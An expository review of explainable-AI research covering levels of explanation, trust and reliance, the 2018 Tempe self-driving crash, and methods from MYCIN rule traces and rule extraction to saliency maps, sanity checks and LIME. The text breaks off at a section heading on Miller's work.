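# Layered frameworks for explainable AI: levels of explanation, user trust and social acceptance

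## Explanations, levels and trust: what the terms mean

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs or behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. One part of it, interpretable machine learning (IML), studies how a trained model turns an input into an output. XAI grew out of separate lines of work, and since about 2017 several authors have tried to organise them by sorting explanations into levels. Some also claim that users and the public will trust and accept AI only if it can explain itself at the higher levels. Judging that claim requires care because "explanation", "level" and "trust" each have several meanings in this literature, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

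### Black boxes and their explanations

A black box is a system whose inner logic people cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two reasons a model may be one. It may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or its owner may keep it secret. The difference matters because publishing a model ends the secrecy but doesn't make a complicated model easier to understand. Even a short formula can be a black box to the person it scores if it is kept secret.

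An explanation can cover one decision or the whole model. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) calls a model globally interpretable when a person can follow its entire reasoning to every possible outcome, and locally interpretable when a person can understand only the reasons for a specific decision. If a bank uses a model to decide on loans, "We refused you because you missed two payments last year" is a local explanation, and a chart of every test the model applies, in order, is a global one. The refused applicant mostly wants the local explanation, but a regulator looking for discrimination needs something closer to the global one, since a bias may show up only across thousands of decisions.

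Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are simple enough to read directly, so they serve as their own explanations. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) calls these models self-interpretable and lists decision trees and regression models as common examples. A regression model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights explain the model globally, and working through the sum with one applicant's figures explains that applicant's result. A post-hoc explanation comes from separate software after the fact. Often that software can work by feeding inputs to the black box and recording the outputs, without access to its inside.

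With post-hoc explanations there is a question of how well they match the model, and the usual measure is fidelity. Write $b$ for the black box and $c$ for a simpler model that imitates it. Run both on the same $n$ inputs and count how often they agree:

$$\text{fidelity}(c,b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[c(x_i)=b(x_i)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two models give the same output and 0 otherwise. If they agree on 900 of 1,000 loan applications, fidelity is 90%. Guidotti and colleagues also allow other scores, as long as they treat the black box's output as the right answer. Fidelity doesn't measure whether either model correctly predicts who repays, so a perfect copy of a bad model has a fidelity of 100%.

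Rudin thinks 90% agreement is much worse than it sounds, because a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which ones. Her more important objection would apply even at 100%, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Her example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Such a model might use age and criminal history but not race. In the data she discusses, both factors correlate with race, so an imitation that used race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. The resulting explanation would be that the model predicts a defendant's arrest because he is black, even though the model doesn't use race. Rudin would prefer the term "summaries of predictions" for such imitations.

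Definitions differ on whether an explanation must be accurate. Guidotti and colleagues require an explanation to be both comprehensible and an accurate proxy for the system that made the decision. Phillips and colleagues count any evidence or reason that accompanies an output as an explanation and make accuracy a separate requirement. Under their definition, a fluent but false account is still an explanation, and it might well be persuasive.

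### The crash in Tempe

A fatal road accident shows how much these distinctions can matter. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck Elaine Herzberg, 49 (Fortune, 2018), as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. The car, a modified Volvo, had approached in autonomous mode at about 45 mph, with one Uber operator in the driver's seat to supervise it.

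The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Path the software predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
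| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software mishandled the data. Each time it changed its classification of an object, it discarded the record of where that object had been, so it could not tell that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

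The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, braking within the permitted limit could not prevent the collision, and the system was designed not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert, began a plan to slow down gradually, and hit her at 39 mph. Volvo's own emergency braking was off, as it always was when Uber's system drove. In Volvo's simulations, it would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movement.

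The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to address automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. They also included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

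The NTSB's first account, its *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, was different. It put the detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds. It also repeated Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", and the operator's statement that she had been monitoring the system's interface. Professional investigators with access to the logs took about eighteen months to get from this account to the final one.

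Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) use this crash as their running example in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, though they misdate it to 2017. They want such a car to be able to explain its actions to its user, insurers, the authorities and the public, without experts having to inspect log files. They also want people to be able to verify the explanation, which the Tempe crash suggests is the harder demand to meet.

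### Four meanings of "level"

There are many true answers to the question of why the car hit Elaine Herzberg. Frameworks that sort such answers into levels do not all use the same criterion.

Dazeley and colleagues define an explanation's level by what it refers to. They argue that most existing methods explain one decision from one piece of data. Higher-level explanations would include the system's beliefs and motivations, its hypotheses about what others intend, its interpretation of cultural expectations, and the process that produced the explanation. "The sensor data matched a bicycle" is a low-level explanation, while "The software expected the bicycle to carry on along the next lane" is higher because it includes a prediction about someone else.

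A scale can also measure what the system can do. Phillips and colleagues sort explanations by degree of interaction. A declarative explanation is a fixed output, such as the reasons a loan system always prints. In one-way interaction, the person can ask the system questions and get answers. In two-way interaction, the system can also ask questions back, as a person would in conversation. Phillips and colleagues present these degrees as styles and don't call them levels, but they are ordered by capability, and in 2021 the researchers knew of no system that had achieved two-way interaction.

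Levels can also describe how much a person understands. Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treats understanding as a spectrum that depends on the explanatory process and on what the explainee, the person receiving the explanation, already knows. Research on situation awareness divides a person's grasp of events into three levels: what is present, what it means, and what will happen next. For the operator in Tempe, these would have been that something was on the road, that it was a woman crossing, and that a collision was seconds away. The same sentence can bring different listeners to different levels.

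Finally, a level can refer to an audience. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) separates explanations for experts, for non-technical users and for wider society. Dazeley and colleagues mention a similar list from a standards group at the engineering body IEEE, which names five kinds of stakeholder: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and the public. These audiences don't obviously form a hierarchy, since it is hard to see in what sense the public ranks above an accident investigator.

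An explanation can easily rank high on one of these scales and low on another. Suppose the car printed one fixed line after the crash: "Predicted that bicycle would continue in left lane." The line is fairly high in content but at the bottom in capability, since nobody can ask the printout anything. An engineer who knew about the discarded tracking records would learn a lot from it, while a bereaved relative would learn almost nothing. So anyone who claims that higher-level explanations earn more trust has to say which scale they mean.

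### Trust and its neighbours

In most of this research, trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to rely on a system when something is at stake. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) argue that someone who loses nothing when a system errs isn't trusting it, so an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. They also hold that people trust a system to do a particular thing, which they call a contract. For example, Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, which provided a fair amount of evidence that the software could follow a lane but very little that it would brake for someone crossing midblock.

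Trustworthiness is a system's capacity to keep the contract, and a person can trust a system that lacks it. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. They call such trust unwarranted and propose testing for it by secretly making the model better or worse and seeing whether the user's trust changes. Trust based on the interface will not change. People can also make the opposite mistake and avoid a system that would have served them well.

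Reliance is behaviour, and it does not require trust. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses "reliance without trust". For example, a bank clerk whose employer insists on a scoring tool uses it all day and may think it worthless. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will do well without relying on it appropriately. If the system is right in 95 cases out of 100, a user who always agrees gets 95 right but accepts all five errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, explanations made people more likely to follow good advice but no better at overriding bad advice.

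Social acceptance is the willingness of users and the wider public to have a system used. Someone may trust a face-recognition camera to identify passers-by correctly and, for that reason, not want one in their street.

Jacovi and Miller argue that an explanation should increase trust in a system that deserves it and increase distrust in one that doesn't. Once the terms are distinguished, increasing trust in every case seems an odd goal. For example, an accurate account of how the Tempe software handled pedestrians, given to the operator a week before the crash, should have made her trust the software less.

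### The assumption behind the frameworks

Most of the frameworks nevertheless start from the simpler idea that a lack of explanation reduces trust and slows acceptance. Dazeley and colleagues propose that the higher kinds of explanation are essential if people are to accept and trust an AI's decisions. But they concede that there is relatively little evidence that existing methods do much to increase trust.

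The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards, has also linked explanation to trust and acceptance. In the news release for its August 2020 draft of *Four Principles*, NIST said that we want machines to be able to explain why they did something, and asked: "After all, why else would we trust AI's decisions?" In the draft, NIST warned that suspicions of bias or unfairness in unexplained systems "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology".

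That October the Center for Data Innovation (2020), a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of data industries, objected that NIST was taking the assumption "at face value". It gave the example of two rain forecasters, one that is right nine times in ten and explains nothing, and another that is right seven times in ten and lists its reasons. Users might well trust the first more. The Center also argued that adoption need not depend on trust, since consumers generally care more about price and quality. It asked NIST to acknowledge how little data there was on whether explainability affects trust or adoption.

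These objections challenge two separate links, one from explanation to trust and one from trust to acceptance, and either could hold without the other. The final version of September 2021 keeps both links. Phillips and colleagues open it with a story about the father of one of them, a cancer patient who trusted his treatment because his oncologist had explained it well. They then write that "it can be assumed" that a system's failure to give its rationale can affect users' trust, and they repeat the warning about slower acceptance. The reason they give for the assumption is the number of calls for explainable systems. Those calls are good evidence that people ask for explanations, but not that they withhold trust when they don't get one.

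## Rule extraction, intelligibility and saliency maps, 1975 to 2019

In the 1970s, the builders of medical advice programs already believed that people would reject a machine that couldn't explain itself, so they made their programs answer questions by displaying the rules they had used. Later researchers faced models with no readable rules. Some tried to derive rules from trained neural networks, some designed models that a doctor could read directly, and some marked the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. These researchers had different users in mind and judged success differently, so the surveys that later classified their methods had to compare methods that answered different questions.

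### Rule traces in expert systems

The MYCIN program advised physicians on treating infections, using if-then rules that its builders had obtained from medical experts. One rule was that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, scored 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. The builders composed all the rules from 60 basic elements and gave each element an English template, so the program could print any rule as a readable sentence.

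An account of how MYCIN explained its reasoning had been published by 1975. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the mechanism in detail. MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that conclude an identity, then tried to establish each rule's conditions by applying further rules or asking the physician. It recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried in a history tree. When MYCIN asked for a fact, the physician could type WHY, and the program would go one step up the tree and print the rule that needed the fact. Typing HOW led down the tree to the evidence for an earlier conclusion.

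In an example from Scott and colleagues, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician responds with WHY. MYCIN lists what it has already established, which is that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection also began outside hospital, a rule concludes with a score of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. A second WHY shows that MYCIN needs the family to identify the organism. If the physician then asks how MYCIN established that the organism is gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician answered. MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion, by finding the rules that would have led to it and reporting what had prevented them from applying.

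A rule trace of this kind achieves high fidelity with almost no extra work, because the program prints the same rules it runs. Scott and colleagues wanted it to give users access to as much of the system's knowledge as possible, and to be usable by novices without training. Their chapter opens with the claim that experts and non-experts are more likely to accept an advice program that can explain its actions. They assume this and do not test it.

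A faithful trace may still omit what the user wants to know. One MYCIN rule recommended treating serious *Pseudomonas* infections with the antibiotic carbenicillin and a drug from the aminoglycoside family. The rule did not include the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other, so a physician who typed WHY saw the rule without that explanation.

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, explained why a program may not contain the reasons for its rules. The programmer needs those reasons to write the rules but does not store them in the program, because it runs correctly without them, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

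Swartout worked on the Digitalis Advisor, a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose poisonous dose is not much larger than its effective one. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows try the program and ask him questions aloud. They asked how the program calculated its figures, why its recommendations made sense and what its questions meant. A rule trace can answer only the first kind of question. An example of the third kind came from a user who was unsure whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but not changing.

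The program's treatment of calcium shows the difference. High calcium in the blood makes digitalis more dangerous, and the original advisor allowed for this. Its explanation listed two steps: setting the "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75 and adding hypercalcemia to its "reasons of reduction". The second step is only record-keeping, and neither gives a physician the reason calcium matters.

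Swartout addressed this by having a second program write the advisor and record its reasons. He gave this program a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model held medical facts, such as that digitalis and low potassium both increase automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. The domain principles were general methods. Under one of them, if a finding makes a drug's dangerous effect more likely, the advisor should check for that finding and lower the dose if it is present. The program matched this principle against the facts, found that it applied to low potassium and to high calcium, and wrote a step for each. When a user typed "why?" in response to a question about potassium, XPLAIN could use the recorded match to explain that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to a life-threatening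 heart rhythm.

Swartout expected most physicians to reject a program that only took in data and gave an answer. His trials, which he did not analyse formally, suggest that medical staff ask for justifications. The trials did not test whether a good justification makes anyone more willing to use the program. XPLAIN also needs someone to enter the relevant facts and principles, so it cannot explain a pattern that a machine finds but no expert has written down.

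### Rules from trained neural networks

Neural networks find such patterns, and they store them as numerical weights. Rule extraction is the attempt to turn the weights back into something like MYCIN's rules. A single artificial neuron is enough to show how it works. Give the neuron three inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights 4, 3 and 2, and let it fire when the weighted sum exceeds 5:

$$y=1 \quad\text{if}\quad 4x_1+3x_2+2x_3>5, \qquad\text{otherwise } y=0$$

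| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Weighted sum | Neuron's output | Output of the rule "$x_1$ and $x_2$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron fires exactly when the first input and at least one of the others are on, so the rule "$x_1$ and ($x_2$ or $x_3$)" reproduces it perfectly. An extraction program can find this rule from the weights by looking for the smallest groups of inputs that pass the threshold by themselves. The first and second inputs do (4 + 3 = 7), and so do the first and third (4 + 2 = 6), but the second and third only reach 5.

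*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the field's standard classification. It uses the term "decompositional" for methods that analyse a network neuron by neuron. In an early example, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik translated existing expert rules into a network, trained it on data and then extracted the revised rules. On problems from molecular biology, the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the network. Decompositional methods have to deal with many possible groups of inputs for each neuron. The number of groups doubles with each additional input, so a neuron with 20 inputs has over a million.

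A pedagogical method ignores the network's weights and learns from its outputs, as a pupil learns from a teacher. For the neuron above, it would feed in all eight input combinations, record the outputs and derive the rule from the resulting table. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and builds a decision tree that imitates it. Since TREPAN needs only outputs, it could in principle imitate other kinds of model too. But 30 yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations, so a pedagogical method usually has to work from a sample, and its measured fidelity depends on which combinations are in the sample. Eclectic methods use both the weights and the outputs.

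The survey also proposed criteria for comparing the results, which *Understanding the data* summarises as the expressive power of the rules, the "translucency" of the method (how far it examines the network's internals) and the quality of the rules. Quality has four parts: fidelity to the network, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency. Accuracy is how often the rules are right about new cases. Comprehensibility is usually measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Rules are consistent if networks trained in separate sessions yield rules that classify new cases in the same way.

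These criteria can conflict even for one neuron. The rule "$x_1$ and $x_2$" is shorter than the perfect rule, but it is wrong when only the first and third inputs are on. It agrees with the neuron on seven of the eight input combinations, so its fidelity is 87.5% if all eight are equally common. If 40% of real cases have only the first and third inputs on, its fidelity drops to 60%.

Fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the network is wrong, because a rule can't both agree with the network and be right. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that researchers should judge rules by only one of the two, choosing fidelity if they want to understand the network and accuracy if they want to use it to discover good rules about the world.

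### Intelligibility, for users and for experts

Counting rules and conditions is a rough way to measure comprehensibility, since it involves no people. Brian Lim and Anind Dey took the other route. They studied context-aware applications, which act on things like a user's location or activity without an explicit command, and they called such an application intelligible if its users could understand what it did and why. Their explanations answer questions that users might ask. For the neuron above, suppose only the first input is on, so that it stays silent:

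- *Why* did it stay silent? The weighted sum was 4, which is not above 5.
- *Why not* fire? Neither the second nor the third input was on.
- *What if* the third input were on as well? It would fire.
- *How to* make it fire? Turn on the first input and at least one of the others.

In 2009 Lim and Dey, with Daniel Avrahami, compared these types of explanation in experiments with more than 200 participants. The participants saw examples of a system's behaviour with automatically generated explanations, then took tests of how well they understood it. "Why" explanations led to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust, though the trust finding does not cover reliance. "Why not" explanations led to lower understanding, but people still performed adequately. Lim and Dey had found that users ask more than these four types of question, so they later built a toolkit that generates answers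 to eight.

In machine learning, "intelligible" usually describes a model that a person can read directly. The best-known case for such models is *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. It begins with a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The project scored its models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model, scored 0.77.

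The researchers nevertheless decided against using the network on patients. Another program in the project had learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have sent home people who badly needed treatment.

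The researchers assumed that the network had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and they knew several ways to correct this. They worried that the network might have learned other dangerous patterns that they could not see. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, but as a single weight that they could change by hand.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that is more flexible than logistic regression and still readable:

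$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death, $g$ converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, and $\beta_0$ is a starting value. Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk score. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of features and appears as a heat map. A model with only the single-feature curves is a generalised additive model (GAM), and adding the pairs makes it a GA2M. The pneumonia model had 46 single features and 10 pairs, so a doctor could view the whole model in 56 graphs.

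The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. They also tried the method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They compared it with two unreadable models, random forests and LogitBoost, which combine many decision trees.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
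| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The readable models lost little or no accuracy on either task. The comparison does not include the 1990s network, but that network had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this pneumonia dataset, which would put it roughly level with the GA2M.

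The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time an expert could see the graph and delete or redraw it. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain looked suspicious for the same reason. Both seemed to lower risk, perhaps because such patients receive care earlier. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, concludes that the 1990s network had probably learned similar things about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had known because the rule learner had produced no rules about either. The decision not to use the network on patients looks right in hindsight.

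The asthma graph has perfect fidelity because the model consists of these graphs, but it can still mislead a reader who takes it as a fact about asthma. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, because those patients received the same intensive care. Someone has to know how hospitals treat asthmatics to find it, so the natural user of this kind of model is a medical expert who inspects and edits it before anyone relies on it.

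### Saliency maps

Graphs of single features are little use for photographs, where each feature is one pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, presented the explanation as another picture. Their network gave every image a score for each of 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the weights would show how much each pixel counted. A deep network computes something far more complicated, but close to one particular image $I_0$ its score $S_c$ for class $c$ behaves approximately like a weighted sum:

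$$S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b, \qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights $w$ are the gradient of the class score with respect to the image. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute weight across the three colour channels. A bright point on the resulting saliency map marks a pixel where a small change would alter the score a lot. The computation is very fast because it takes a single backward pass through the network.

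"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" (2013) tested its saliency maps by using them to locate objects. In the localisation contest of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained without any information about where the objects were. But locating objects is a questionable test of an explanation, because an accurate map should highlight whatever the network relies on. If a network recognises wolves by the snow around them, the map should highlight the snow.

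The gradient can also miss what matters altogether. Take a model with one input and the score

$$S(x)=\min(x,1)$$

At $x=3$ the score is 1, and small changes to $x$ leave it at 1, so the gradient is zero and the saliency map is blank, even though setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the score to 0. Researchers call this saturation. A doctor might encounter it in a model whose risk score is already at its maximum because of a patient's fever, so another tenth of a degree doesn't change the score.

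Integrated gradients, a later method, deals with saturation by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline $\bar{x}$, which stands for the absence of the feature, to the actual input:

$$E_{\mathrm{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar{x})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the input by the average gradient gives $3\times\tfrac{1}{3}=1$, the whole score. Another common variant, which multiplies the input by the gradient at that input, still gives $3\times 0=0$.

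### The sanity checks

By 2018 researchers had many kinds of saliency map to choose from and often judged them by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that a map should pass before anyone uses it to study a model. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a fresh network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images. Its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network, because a map that stays the same cannot be explaining how images relate to their labels.

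They ran the tests on several networks, including Inception v3, a large image classifier. Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharp pictures by setting negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed because those pictures hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed.

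In an integrated gradients map of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were scrambled almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A viewer could easily mistake the map for a valid explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues traced part of this effect to the input. Several methods approximately multiply the gradient by the input. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape remains visible. They also showed that gradients in a simple untrained convolutional network tend to pick out edges. Some saliency maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model. An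 edge detector's output can look convincing because people expect an explanation to highlight an object's edges.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed how much the failures prove. Each image in its experiments contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network was trained to identify the digit and another the shape, so a good map should mark only the object that determines the answer. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed a modified version of the test on these tasks. The original result therefore depends partly on the images. When a picture contains one prominent object, maps of a trained network and a random one may look alike because there is little else to mark. This weakens the general case against guided backpropagation, but a map that ignores a network's weights is still not useful for debugging that network.

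The tests have remained in use. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) includes both among its evaluation methods, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies weight randomisation to a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. The maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised, and the researchers concluded that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test cannot establish this, because a map that depends on the model's weights may still misrepresent the model, as the plain gradient does for $\min(x,1)$.

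### LIME and the wolf in the snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for explaining a single prediction of any classifier. LIME queries the model without looking inside, as the rule-extraction method TREPAN does, and concentrates on the neighbourhood of a single input, as a saliency map does.

The program first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are words, and for an image they are patches of similar pixels. It then creates thousands of variations by removing some of the parts, runs the black box on each variation, and fits a simple model to the answers. Formally, it looks for

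$$\hat{g}=\arg\min_{g\in G}\big[\,\Omega(g)+\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)\,\big]$$

where $f$ is the black box, $G$ is a family of simple models and $g$ is a candidate from it. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ grows with the complexity of $g$, and in practice it forbids more than a fixed number of words or patches. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near the input $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

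Each $z$ is a variation of the input $x$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of $x$ that variation keeps. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for variations that resemble $x$, so mistakes near $x$ count more than mistakes far away.

LIME has no trouble with $\min(x,1)$, because it removes the input entirely, sees the score fall from 1 to 0 and assigns the input a weight of 1. The three-input neuron is harder. Fitting a weighted sum to all eight rows of its table, with equal importance for each row, gives

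$$g(z')=0.625\,z'_1+0.125\,z'_2+0.125\,z'_3$$

The weights correctly show that the first input matters most, but not that it needs to be combined with another input to make the neuron fire. If 0.5 or more counts as firing, $g$ fires when only the first input is on, but the neuron doesn't. The fidelity of $g$ is seven out of eight, the same as for the rule "$x_1$ and $x_2$", though the error is in a different row. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is strongly non-linear even near the input, and that the choice of parts limits what LIME can express. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, which no selection of patches can convey.

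LIME's developers judged it mainly by whether it helps people decide which models to trust. One experiment used a classifier that sorts online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On religious and atheist websites, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%). People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, mostly picked the second version as the better one after seeing explanations from both, whereas choosing by accuracy on the original test would have favored the first.

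In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to call any animal on a snowy background a wolf. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The ten included a husky labelled as a wolf and a wolf labelled as a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the background, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

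Highlighting a patch of snow is the kind of explanation that Dazeley and colleagues class as low-level and "narrow". It still reduced unwarranted trust in the classifier, which is what Jacovi and Miller want explanations to do. But the experiment was small and had no good classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether the students became better at telling good models from bad ones or just more suspicious after a second look at the same ten pictures.

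## From flat surveys to graded scales, 2017 to 2023

Decision trees, readable risk models, saliency maps and LIME all count as explanation methods, but they solve different problems. Guidotti and colleagues classified the methods by problem. For each one they specified what the researcher starts with and what the method has to return:

| Problem | Starting material | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
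| Model explanation | Black box $b$ and dataset $D$ | A readable model that imitates all of $b$ | TREPAN's decision tree |
| Outcome explanation | $b$, $D$ and one case $x$ | The reasons for the output on $x$ | LIME's highlighted patch of snow |
| Inspection | $b$ and $D$ | A picture of how $b$ behaves | A graph of how the output changes as one input varies |
| Transparent design | $D$ only | A readable model, with no black box | The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues |

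This is a useful index for a programmer who knows what she has and what she wants to produce, but its categories have no order. Saliency maps and decision trees are used to answer different questions, so a saliency map isn't an inferior decision tree.

The scheme also has no place for the person who receives the explanation. For a single outcome, Guidotti and colleagues write the explanation $e$ as

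$$e=\varepsilon_l(b,c_l,x)$$

where $c_l$ is a simple model that imitates the black box for cases like $x$, and $\varepsilon_l$ is the procedure that turns all this into something a human can understand. The same three inputs always give the same explanation, so a cardiologist and her patient would receive identical text.

Guidotti and colleagues note that someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, while a loan officer with time to spare may prefer an exhaustive one. But only a few of the works they reviewed considered the user's expertise, and none measured how long people take to understand an explanation. A later survey, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), reorganised the same categories by type of data, which again helps programmers more than patients.

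### Miller's case for starting from people

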